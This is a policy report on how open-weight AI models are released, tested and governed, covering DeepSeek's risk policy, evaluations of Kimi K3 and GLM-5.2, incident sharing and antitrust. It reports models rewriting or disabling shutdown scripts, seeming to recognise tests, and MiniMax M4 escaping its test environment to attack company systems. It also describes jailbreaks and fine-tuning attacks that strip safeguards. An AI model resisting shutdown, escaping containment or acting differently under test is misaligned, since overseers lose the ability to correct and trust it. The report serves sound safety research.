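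For stronger models, Thinking Machines proposes staged release, which widens access step by step. OpenAI staged GPT-2 by publishing successively larger versions over nine months, whereas Thinking Machines would change what people can do with a single model. Selected defenders would first use it on the company's servers to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. Vetted defenders could then fine-tune it there to build protective tools, while the company watched for misuse and could withdraw access. Vetted safety researchers could study the model's internal workings. The public would have monitored access before anyone could download the weights, and the company might decide never to allow downloads.

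Staging the release is sensible because weights cannot be recalled, and the company does most of its learning while it can still change its mind. But it has yet to decide what evidence would justify moving to the next stage, what should stop the process, or how to measure whether society is ready, though it promises a more detailed framework. It also recognises that the stages must move quickly to be useful. If a rival is likely to publish a similar model in four months, a year of staging would protect people for only those four months.

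### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Reviewers who find a dangerous ability in a finished model can usually recommend only delaying the release, offering the model as a hosted service or improving its refusals. Filtering the training data is another option, but reviewers have to suggest it before training begins. The best-known experiment with filtering was a collaboration between UK AISI and EleutherAI, the open-research group that Leahy co-founded a year after he withheld his copy of GPT-2.

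For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. The models differed mainly in how thoroughly the researchers had filtered out training data that could help someone make a biological weapon. The researchers first used a list of technical terms to flag suspicious documents, then used a small language model to select which of those to remove. Filtering took less than 1% of the total computation.

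The filtered models scored close to chance on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, and their general abilities did not noticeably suffer. The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Breaking the filtered models took more than ten times as much training as breaking models protected by the usual methods, which modify a model after it has learned the material.

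A filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the question, so a user with the right papers could get help understanding them. The researchers recommended combining filtering with other defences. The attack used 300 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the original training data, which is small by industrial standards. A serious attacker could use more computation, though finding enough suitable text might be harder.

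It is uncertain how well the result will carry over to much larger models. Thinking Machines considers filtering promising, partly because much of biology consists of specific findings that a model can learn only by reading them. But the company warns that a capable model may work out what the filter removed, and that dangerous knowledge may be hard to separate from ordinary science. OpenAI filtered biological material from the training data of gpt-oss, but Casper and colleagues judged that filtering ineffective.

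### DeepSeek's policy

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its standing procedure for deciding which weights to release. 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026) reports that the company describes the policy as an internal framework. The policy covers four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation such as large-scale deception, and loss of control, which includes a model copying or improving itself without human direction.

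DeepSeek will assess hosted services and downloadable weights separately, so a model that is fit for its website may not be fit for download. *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (凤凰网, 2026) describes three kinds of test, which measure what a model can do, what it tends to do, and how well the safeguards work. The difference between ability and tendency matters because a model that can deceive people may not tend to do so, as *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) explains.

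The company then assigns the model a level in each risk area by comparing it with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed ones. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that overall benchmark rank does not determine the level. A model with ordinary general scores could therefore be at the highest level for hacking.

| Level | The model's ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
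|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | An analysis of how close the model comes to the company's red lines, measures to reduce the risk, consideration of a phased release, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | The same analysis, with a documented safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line, and approval by the committee |

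Every model that DeepSeek may publish, at any level, must be tested in all four areas without the filters that run on the company's servers. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026), the committee has at least seven members, including a chairperson and two vice-chairpersons. The members come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams and may invite outside experts when necessary.

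ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) adds that the teams that test models must be independent of those that manage releases. Each future release should also include a statement of the risks the company assessed and its reasons for publishing. This part of the policy will be fairly easy to check, because anyone can see whether the next model comes with such a statement.

The policy improves on the Chinese pledge that DeepSeek signed in 2024 because it attaches conditions to particular releases. Its main weakness is that DeepSeek judges itself and doesn't have to involve outsiders. The red lines have no numerical limits, so much depends on expert opinion, and the company has not promised to publish its full analysis of the safety margin for its strongest models. 刘 doubts that companies will strictly enforce their own rules when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

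The tests may also be too weak. Testing a model with server-side filters switched off shows how it behaves when first downloaded, with its trained refusals still in place. OpenAI and Thinking Machines went further by fine-tuning their models to remove those refusals.

### Concordia AI's evaluation

About a week before the policy appeared, Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, published a test that DeepSeek had commissioned of the August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), the two agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the results, and DeepSeek had no right to review, revise or veto the findings.

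The consultancy compared V4 Pro with its April predecessor, two other Chinese open-weight models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. V4 Pro's dangerous abilities were below those of the best open-weight and closed models in every area. It could help a user find and exploit weaknesses in software, but it could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It did better than human comparison groups on some biology tests and could help with laboratory problems. It was safer than the April version.

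The safeguards performed less well. When testers adapted their attacks to get round them, the model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. External filters, which people who download the model don't get, recovered between 18 and 47 points. In tests of whether the model would allow a shutdown, it rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases without filters and in 12% with them. Concordia AI advises caution about these figures because the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested.

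This evaluation had two large limitations for an open-weight model. The testers used DeepSeek's online interface and did not fine-tune the model, so the results do not show the worst case. They also published their findings more than three months after the date in the model's name, too late to advise DeepSeek before this release, though the findings could inform its next decision. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*, reports that Tencent, by contrast, had two safety firms, Alice and Fangcun AI, test its Hy4 model before release in November.

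### What caused the policy?

The short gap between the evaluation and the policy is weak evidence that one led to the other, because a company is unlikely to have designed a three-level system, set up a committee and written 12 pages in a week. DeepSeek may have seen results before publication, and it may have planned both projects together. The findings also don't explain the policy very well. If DeepSeek agreed with Concordia AI's measurements, V4 Pro would be at L1 in every area, so the new rules would have required little more than standard checks before its release.

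The evidence that Concordia AI influenced the policy's content is better. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek's red-line categories draw on a framework that Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. If so, Concordia AI's most useful contribution may have been its years of general work on classifying risks, which gave DeepSeek a framework to draw on when it wanted a policy.

State pressure could explain the timing. In October the Chinese government proposed export restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including large models (界面新闻, *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用*, 2026). A week later, state media said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had clearance (Stan, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, 2026). A developer that needs official approval to do business abroad has good reason to look responsible, even if no official has asked it for a policy.

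Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, reports that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had also announced new restrictions to limit misuse. A single consultant's report on DeepSeek would not explain the other companies' restrictions, so a shared cause seems more likely. It could be government encouragement, alarm at the year's incidents, or the growing ability of the models. An academic quoted in the article calls the tighter rules self-initiated, but the article appeared in the Global Times, a state newspaper, so the quote is weak evidence that the state was not involved. DeepSeek has not publicly explained why it acted when it did.

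### What MiniMax kept back

MiniMax, another Chinese developer, launched its M4 model on 3 December and planned to publish the weights several weeks later, according to 爱范儿's *新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026). The company has restricted some of the model's abilities in the general version and will offer them to a limited group of research institutions in China.

Ma reports that in MiniMax's own tests, M4 broke modern encryption schemes that had passed expert review and had no publicly known weaknesses. It found and repaired many serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source software. It also combined several weaknesses to escape its test environment and attack MiniMax's systems, after which the company strengthened its defences.

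MiniMax found something dangerous and publicly announced that it would hold part of it back, which is a stronger example of restraint than most pledges. The company made the discoveries and the decision itself, so this is not an example of outside advice. How much the restriction will achieve depends on how the company made it. If it only trained the general version to decline certain requests, the restriction will be easy to undo. If the restricted abilities come from extra training that the general version never had, the restriction is more likely to last, though a skilled group could try to repeat the training.

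Only Chinese institutions will have access to the restricted abilities, which is also awkward because maintainers of open-source software around the world would benefit from M4's help in finding flaws. Export rules may have left MiniMax little choice.

### Marginal risk and its rising baseline

OpenAI, Thinking Machines and DeepSeek all judge a new model largely by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of models people can already download. This makes sense because, if an equally capable model is freely available, withholding another deprives honest users of its benefits and does little to hinder criminals. In 2024 Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out a method for assessing marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. An assessor should identify a particular threat, establish the existing risk and defences, and then determine how much risk the open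 model adds and how easily people could defend against it. Many of the studies they examined had skipped some of these steps.

Small increases in risk can accumulate when developers apply the standard repeatedly. Suppose that each release adds 5% to the existing risk, and that everyone regards 5% as too small to matter. The risk after each release becomes the baseline for the next. If the starting level is *R*, the level after *n* releases is *R* × 1.05ⁿ. After ten releases it is about 63% above the original baseline, and after 15 it has more than doubled. Every developer has followed the rule, but nobody has decided whether the total increase is acceptable.

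The figures are an illustration, because nobody can measure risk this precisely, but the pattern is realistic. OpenAI published gpt-oss even though it might slightly increase the biological ability available in open models, and the next developer could include gpt-oss in its baseline. Half a dozen companies publish several models a year, so ten releases may not take long. A release that adds nothing does not raise the baseline, and Inkling may have been one of these. The baseline rises when a model is slightly more capable than the best available, and progress in open-weight models depends on such releases.

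Defenders of the standard can reply that harm does not grow in proportion to the abilities available to the public. People repair software, improve their monitoring and learn what attackers are doing, so a given model becomes less dangerous over time. Thinking Machines similarly argues that a model held back today may be safe enough to publish later. Closed models also raise the baseline, since determined criminals can sometimes get round their safeguards. A single developer cannot control the total, because the baseline still rises if it refuses to publish while its rivals continue.

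This reply is strongest for hacking, where defenders can use the same models and sometimes repair a flaw within days. It is weaker for biology, where a new vaccine or a better system for detecting outbreaks can take years. New models arrive every few weeks, so there is less reason to expect defences to keep up. The last point is correct about a single developer, but it also supports setting a common limit, which comparing each model with the previous one cannot provide.

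A simple improvement would be for developers to compare each new model with the best open-weight model from a fixed date as well as the best one today, which would reveal gradual increases in capability. A limit on what any published model can do would be stronger still. DeepSeek's red lines are supposed to work this way, but the company requires the red-line analysis only at L2 and L3. If a rival published a model that crossed a red line, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model would be at L1 and would need only the standard assessment, even though the baseline had become more dangerous.

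### Did the advice change anything?

Showing that advice changed a release requires knowing what the developer planned beforehand, what the advisers recommended, and what the developer then did differently. The developer could record its plans, including a provisional release date, before the review began, and the advisers could publish their recommendations afterwards. A delay, a retrained model or a decision not to offer the model for download would then be reasonably good evidence, especially if it cost the developer money.

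Leahy's case meets this standard because he announced a date, listened to objections and explained why he had changed his mind. The gpt-oss reviewers changed the tests, but there is no public sign that they changed the release. Inkling's testers reported no problem serious enough to stop publication, so their work does not show whether the company would have accepted unwelcome advice. There may be better examples that were never publicized, since a company that abandons a model after a bad report has little reason to announce it, and its advisers may have promised confidentiality.

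Payment makes favourable reports harder to trust. A paid tester may hope for another contract, and an unpaid one may still need the developer's permission to see the next model early. Even an honest tester may therefore choose easier tests, describe the results more gently or agree to a narrower question. Concordia AI dealt with part of the problem by fixing its fee in advance and refusing DeepSeek a veto, but a tester working under such terms can still hope for future work.

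In October Fangcun AI tested a different DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash, with no funding or special access from the company. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that, after a warning, the model disabled the software meant to shut it down in 39% of tests, but in only 2% when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Concordia AI's paid evaluation produced a similar headline figure of 40% without filters. The close match is partly coincidence because the models and tests were different, but it is mildly encouraging that the paid tester clearly did not hide an embarrassing result.

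Testers of open-weight models are unusually independent because they no longer need the developer's permission after publication. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* describes how Concordia AI was already monitoring models from 15 developers, including DeepSeek, before it published the commissioned report. Other researchers can download the same weights, repeat a paid tester's work and try the fine-tuning that the tester left out. A developer could strengthen this check by letting its advisers publish their methods on the day of release.

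## Sharing evaluations, warnings and incident reports

A test result or warning is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it in time. For a hosted model, that is usually the developer. Once an open-weight model is released, the people best placed to act are defenders, hosting companies and everyone who runs a copy, and the developer does not know who most of them are.

Information about risks travels by three main routes.

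| Route | What people share | Who can act on it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a developer to governments or other developers | Training plans, dangerous abilities, ways round safeguards, attempted thefts | Officials preparing defences, and developers checking their own models | Possibly months before release |
| From a tester to the public | Scores, comparisons with other models, findings on safeguards | The developer, if the weights are not yet out; otherwise defenders and people choosing a model | Seven days after launch for Kimi K3, 31 days for GLM-5.2 |
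| From users to the developer | Flaws and incidents they come across | The developer, in its next version; modifiers and hosts, in their own copies | Sometimes days for a hosted model; for a downloaded copy, whenever its holder chooses |

### Testing Kimi K3 before its weights came out

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and said it would publish the weights by 27 July. This gave outsiders 11 days to test the model while Moonshot could still withhold the weights. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published their results on 23 July in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot released the weights on schedule four days later.

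The assessment covered only hacking. Its main benchmark, ExploitBench, consists of 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. The score is the percentage of milestones it reaches, which range from simple ones, such as causing a crash, to running any code the attacker chooses. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the previous month's best open-weight model at hacking. Kimi K3 never reached the highest milestone, which the strongest models reached on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

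The agencies also ran the 32-step simulated network attack that UK AISI had used on GLM-5.2. On average, Kimi K3 got to step 17, GLM-5.2 to step 11, and the strongest American models to step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven runs out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself if someone told it to and gave it access to the network. Even one success in ten is a concern because an attacker can try again, though failed attempts on a real network might set off alarms.

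Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting these attacks. The testers had switched off the American models' filters to measure their full ability, but someone misusing the public version of a closed model has to get past its filters first. The scores therefore probably understate how attractive Kimi K3 is to a criminal.

The agencies were right to call the assessment preliminary. Because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, they could run only some of their tests, and they estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, with a wide margin of error. They don't explain the limit, but one plausible reason is that running confidential tasks on a developer's servers may reveal them to the developer. They report no attempt to fine-tune the model, so the results do not show the worst case. They updated the page on 12 August, so some of its details may date from after the release.

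Moonshot could have responded by delaying the weights or keeping Kimi K3 available only as a hosted service. Neither agency could require either step, and four days was too short to retrain the model and test it again. Moonshot could also use the results to argue for going ahead, because Kimi K3 was well behind the closed models. But it was ahead of GLM-5.2, so releasing it would raise the baseline for the next open-weight model. Nobody had set a limit that the agencies could measure Kimi K3 against.

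The finding on safeguards mattered less after 27 July, but the measurement of the model's ability was still useful. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, Kimi K3 had scored close to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on popular benchmarks, and a company that relied on those scores would have overestimated the model's skill at hacking. The assessment gave defenders a better idea of what the model could do for anyone with the hardware to run its 2.8 trillion parameters, the size given in TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

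### Testing GLM-5.2 after release

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June. CAISI (2026) completed its assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July, too late to affect the release.

The GLM-5.2 report is much more thorough than the Kimi K3 report, partly because GLM-5.2's weights were available. For *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI's staff downloaded the model from Hugging Face and ran it on their own cloud servers. They reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that they had set it up correctly. They didn't need permission, and none of their private test questions passed through Z.ai's systems.

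CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and about as good at hacking as a closed model four months older. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On a software test that CAISI had built itself and kept private, so that no developer could have trained on it, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the earlier Opus 4.6. Z.ai had published no results of its own on hacking, on safeguards or on resistance to hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads. (CAISI gives GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score as 21.4%, not the 24% in the Kimi K3 assessment. Neither document explains the difference, which is too small to change the ranking.)

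GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious questions about hacking, even when testers used publicly known jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round refusals. But it attempted all ten exploit-building tasks without refusing, apparently because none of them stated a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did. CAISI measured how detailed those answers were but not whether they were accurate, so the test does not show whether they would help anyone. CAISI left the model's trained refusals in place throughout, and describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

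The two assessments show that a hosted period can give evaluators time to test a model before its weights are public, if the period is long enough. CAISI took 22 days to finish testing GLM-5.2 and nine more to publish its report. If Z.ai had offered the model as a service for five weeks and given CAISI the weights privately, the report could have come out before the weights were public. Moonshot's 11 days allowed only a partial test. MiniMax plans to wait several weeks before publishing M4's weights, which would be long enough for a proper study if it let outsiders do one.

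### What developers tell governments and one another

Developers know about a model long before any tester does. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) suggests that they tell the public or their governments about a large training run before it starts. They could give its expected dates, the computing power it will use, the kind of data, the abilities they expect, and who will test the result and for how long. Officials could then reserve testers and prepare defences months ahead. They could also check whether the answers are consistent, and ask for an explanation if a company reports an enormous training run but predicts a modest model.

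Belfield argues that this would be a small burden on companies, since they already have the information. His proposal isn't specific to open-weight models, but it would work well for them if developers also declared whether and when they planned to publish the weights. The forecasts would sometimes be wrong, because training can produce abilities that nobody expected.

Six American companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) share warnings with one another through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. They have piloted a voluntary agreement that members signed in March 2025. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes the agreement as covering attempts to steal or tamper with models, model abilities that could cause large-scale harm, and weaknesses such as jailbreaks. Recipients may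 use the information only to improve safety and security.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, details of security weaknesses and improved safety procedures. They have also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and hacking requests that could serve good or bad purposes. The Forum says this has made members' models safer, but it gives no figures and names no model that a company changed or delayed because of a warning, so outsiders can't verify the claim.

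Warnings about jailbreaks are most useful to companies that host their models and can block a new jailbreak the same day. An open-weight developer can use them only to train its next model. Information about dangerous abilities is more useful to such a developer, if it arrives before the weights are released. If a rival found that some training method made a model much better at designing pathogens, Meta or OpenAI would want to know before releasing weights trained the same way. Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral would too, but they are not members of the Forum. The Forum plans to try sharing information with other frontier companies.

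The Forum also distinguishes voluntary sharing from incident reporting, which means formally notifying an authority, usually under a legal duty, after a defined kind of event. It warns that companies will share less if sharing voluntarily can trigger a duty to report. This is probably true, but separating the two also suits the Forum's members, because it can keep bad news from regulators.

### Flaws in models with thousands of copies

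People who find a fault in a model often don't know whom to tell. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. They define a "flaw" as anything that allows a system to break a safety or security policy, whether or not it has caused harm. An "incident" is an event that has already caused harm or broken a policy. Four of the systems belonged to developers, who accepted reports only about their own products. The other eight belonged to security organisations or incident databases and accepted reports about any system. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports.

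A single jailbreak can work on many companies' models, but recipients of a report do not pass it on by default, so the person who found the jailbreak has to fill in a different form for each company. Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, a single form with six required questions that can send the same report to several developers, security organisations and databases at once. It puts into practice part of the plan in a 2025 paper by Longpre and others, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which called for standard reports, a promise from developers not to punish people who test models in good faith, and a shared system for sending each report to everyone affected. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Hugging Face helped to develop FLARE-AI. The consultation included several companies that publish weights, such as Meta, Nvidia and Cohere, but none of the Chinese developers.

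Sending a report to the right developer solves most of the problem for a hosted model but is only a first step for an open-weight one. Suppose a researcher finds that a certain phrase makes a popular model write insecure code, and the developer publishes a corrected version. People with the old version keep the fault until they replace it. Everyone who has fine-tuned the old weights must repeat that work on the new ones or make their own repair, and so must anyone who has built on those altered versions. Some of them will have lost interest in the project. If the flaw is a weak safeguard, some users will prefer to keep it.

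A useful report would therefore go to the original developer, the site that hosts the files, the companies that sell access to the model and the publishers of its most popular variants. Nobody could write individually to all the publishers of Qwen's 170,000 variants. But many variants on Hugging Face carry a label naming the model they came from, and an automated system could in principle use those labels to pass on a warning.

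There is some evidence on what happens when a warning is public but nobody sends it to the people using the model. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, traced 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security database had flagged, for example because they could run hidden code when loaded. Programmers referred to 3,757 of these models, or 22%, in more than 5,000 public software projects. The researchers also traced flagged models to 419 fine-tuned descendants and over 1,200 working applications. One flagged model for detecting sentiment in text had 655,000 downloads and 24 descendants, some of which had inherited the unsafe file format. In the code they analysed for common patterns, they found no sign that programmers checked where a model came from or cleaned it before use.

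These were ordinary security flaws, which programmers have good reason to avoid, so warnings about misuse would probably be less effective. But the figures don't measure how many people saw a warning and ignored it. Some of the code may have been written before the flag was added, and the flag may have led programmers to avoid some of the 78% of models that appeared in no project.

Researchers are also trying to repair altered copies directly. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) presents a patch that an organisation can apply to a fine-tuned model without further training. This would help a company that has downloaded someone else's variant and doesn't know exactly how it was trained. The researchers studied small models of one to two billion parameters and do not claim that the patch restores safety perfectly. The patch also helps only if whoever runs the model wants it to be safer and chooses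 to apply it.

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor collect reports about any AI system, which helps researchers and governments see what kinds of harm are becoming common. Nobody has to respond to an entry. The databases probably miss much of the misuse of open-weight models, because a model run on a criminal's own computer leaves no records with a provider, and the victim of a fraud may never learn which model wrote the message.

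### Competition law

Competitors that discuss safety can face legal risk. Felstead (2025) identifies the main concerns under American antitrust law as agreements to restrict output, agreements to divide a market and the exchange of sensitive information. A warning about a jailbreak carries little risk, but a promise between two companies to hold back their next models looks much more like a cartel, whatever the motive.

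According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, a researcher who finds a weakness that may exist in other companies' models has to ask a lawyer before calling anyone, and cautious lawyers tend to say no. The government withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024, and an official opinion on a particular plan often takes months. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had discussed how to recognise distillation but never how to counter it, because of antitrust concerns.

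Meserole speaks for companies that would benefit from looser rules, and the article's writers helped to shape the bill they recommend. Just Security also concedes that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may limit cooperation. The legal obstacle is narrower than the companies' complaints suggest. Belfield points out that sharing information with the public or a government should not raise competition concerns in the way that private exchanges between rivals can, so competition law does not explain why a developer withholds its own safety results.

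Members of both parties introduced the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) on 23 July. The bill would let competitors exchange information about listed dangers, including AI-assisted weapons, loss of control over a model, and theft or distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran. Competitors could also agree to delay or limit a model's release if they first notified the Justice Department in writing. A company that relied on the exemption in court would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and almost solely to address these dangers. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) lists Google and the advocacy group Encode AI among the bill's supporters.

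The clause on delays matters most for open weights. When Leahy withheld his copy of GPT-2, other people published theirs within weeks. Under the bill, companies close to building models with the same dangerous ability could agree not to publish them. Companies that sell closed models could also use such an agreement to keep useful weights off the market. The requirement to prove their purpose gives some protection against this, and the attorney general could ask a court to stop them. But they would not have to wait for approval, and the public would not see their notice. The bill's explicit ban on price-fixing, market division and boycotts covers the clause on sharing information but not the one on delays, which looks like an oversight worth correcting.

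Antitrust exemptions became much harder to argue for in September, after Anthropic's chief executive asked for permission for rivals to coordinate a slower pace of development. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) quotes Andrew Ferguson, who heads one of the two federal antitrust agencies, giving his personal opinion that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) revealed an attempt to pass an exemption as part of other legislation. A private lawsuit followed, alleging harm to paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). In October, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) dismissed the companies'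 request as "a ruse". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* shows that the administration had taken a similar view.

Most antitrust specialists surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, but many thought official guidance would help. One said that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another doubted that the law lets agencies accept less competition in exchange for other benefits, such as safety. Just Security replies that federal guidance cannot stop private lawsuits or claims under state law, and the September lawsuit shows that private plaintiffs are willing to sue. Guidance would still be a sensible start for exchanging warnings and test results, where the legal risk is low and the agencies could act quickly. Agreements to delay a release probably need legislation.

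### An exemption in return for open weights

On 23 October the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, published *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* by Gupta, Fuller and Speer. The paper proposes that laboratories claiming the exemption be required to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation. The paper is mainly concerned with competition with China, and argues that software developers build on Qwen and DeepSeek partly because American open releases are infrequent and unpredictable.

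The proposal has safety advantages. An outside evaluator could delay a release, which none of the testers of Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 or Inkling could do. A published timetable would also let testers and defenders prepare months ahead, instead of having only 11 days.

But a release schedule would give everyone involved a reason to want models to pass. If models kept failing, the public would not get the releases it had been promised, and the laboratories might lose their exemption. Evaluators would therefore need secure funding and a standard that stayed the same from one release to the next.

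A deeper difficulty is that the deal protects a laboratory's warnings only if it promises future releases, which carry their own risks. A laboratory might find that its new model was too dangerous to publish in any form, and that rivals using similar methods needed to know. Legal protection for a warning matters most in such a case, and it should not depend on that promise. Congress could avoid this by protecting warnings unconditionally and requiring open releases only in exchange for the right to coordinate delays.

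The specialists in the Chamber of Commerce survey were asked about exemptions in general, not this plan, but their worry that safety could be a cover for collusion still applies to it. Regular open releases would partly compensate customers. The laboratories have a different objection, which is that publishing the weights would make their models even easier to copy. The Manhattan Institute acknowledges that they keep even older models closed partly because they fear distillation.

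### Trade secrets and distrust

Companies have commercial reasons to withhold information even when the law allows them to share it. Belfield notes that training dates and computing budgets can reveal a company's costs and release plans to its rivals. Publishing a model's weights does not reveal its training data, which is even more sensitive because it can be a competitive advantage and a full description might help copyright holders sue.

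Belfield proposes publishing a general statement and giving the details to trusted bodies such as the company's home government. This works less well for Chinese open-weight models, which people download all over the world. Moonshot could tell the Chinese government everything about Kimi K3 without British or American defenders learning any of it.

Relations between the two countries make direct sharing unlikely. The Kimi K3 assessment appeared in the same week that Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling an American model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* then treated the low hacking scores as support for the accusation, on the theory that a model trained on another's answers picks up some skills better than others. The inference is weak, because Moonshot may have put less effort into training the model to hack. But the article shows how a safety test can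 be used as evidence in a trade dispute, which gives other developers a reason not to cooperate.

CAISI's reports may add to the suspicion. Their charts compare American and Chinese models, and the report on GLM-5.2 includes Z.ai's revenue and stock market value, which have nothing to do with safety. A Chinese company could reasonably conclude that the agency is studying a competitor as well as a risk. Under the Senate bill, a Chinese company's development of advanced AI can itself count as a danger that American companies may cooperate against.

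Public reports avoid some of this distrust because anyone can read them without being admitted to a group. Moonshot's staff could read the Kimi K3 results on the same day as everyone else. Testers whom the developer already trusts can also help, as Concordia AI did with its published evaluation of DeepSeek.

### Warnings that help attackers

A public report that a model will help with hacking informs criminals as well as defenders. Software security researchers usually tell the developer privately, wait for a fix and then publish. With an open-weight model, there is no clear point at which to publish, because the fix never reaches every copy. Keeping the flaw secret also gives less protection, since anyone can download the model and look for it.

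How much testers publish should depend on what readers can do with the information. CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 never refused to build exploits probably told attackers little, because they could have discovered it in an afternoon, but defenders learned not to rely on the model's refusals. If a model finds an unknown flaw in a widely used program, the testers should tell the program's maintainers first, because they can repair it for most users whatever happens to the model. The decision is harder in biology, because a working set of questions that draws out instructions for making a pathogen would help an attacker at once, and ordinary readers could do nothing with it. CAISI publishes how often models answered its sensitive biology questions but keeps the questions private.

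The Frontier Model Forum intends to share some of its tools only through trusted channels because it considers them too sensitive to publish. This is reasonable, but it leaves the best tools with large American companies. A small developer whose staff know little about biological weapons may need them more than Google does when it is about to publish its first capable model.

For some harms, handling the evidence is legally risky. Using altered image models to produce child sexual abuse material is one of the best-documented abuses of open-weight models, but someone who discovers that a model can do this may commit a crime by saving or sending an example. Of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues examined, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on how to report such cases. FLARE-AI now gives guidance too, but most of the systems still do not.

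## Hosting sites, licences and documentation

Most people who modify or run an open-weight model never deal with its developer, but many rely on other companies to host the files, rent them computers or process payments. Those companies can set their own rules and refuse to serve anyone who breaks them.

### From upload to user

Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* gives the fullest account of who could do what. It grew out of a workshop that the non-profit held in April 2024 with GitHub, a code-sharing site. The guidance lists 15 measures and assigns each to the original developer, the people who adapt the model, the hosting site or the companies that build applications on it. To limit sexual images made without the subject's consent, for example, a developer can screen its training data, an adapter can add filters, a hosting site can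 remove models tailored to producing such images, and an application can detect abuse and take reports. GitHub's *Advancing responsible practices for open source AI* explains that policymakers often understand companies that control a whole service better than they understand this chain of separate groups.

A model on its way from developer to user passes several points where somebody can say no.

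| Step | Who can refuse | How people get round it |
|---|---|---|
| A developer uploads the weights | The hosting site | Use another site or share the files directly |
| Someone downloads them | The developer or the site, through an access gate | Get a copy from someone who has one |
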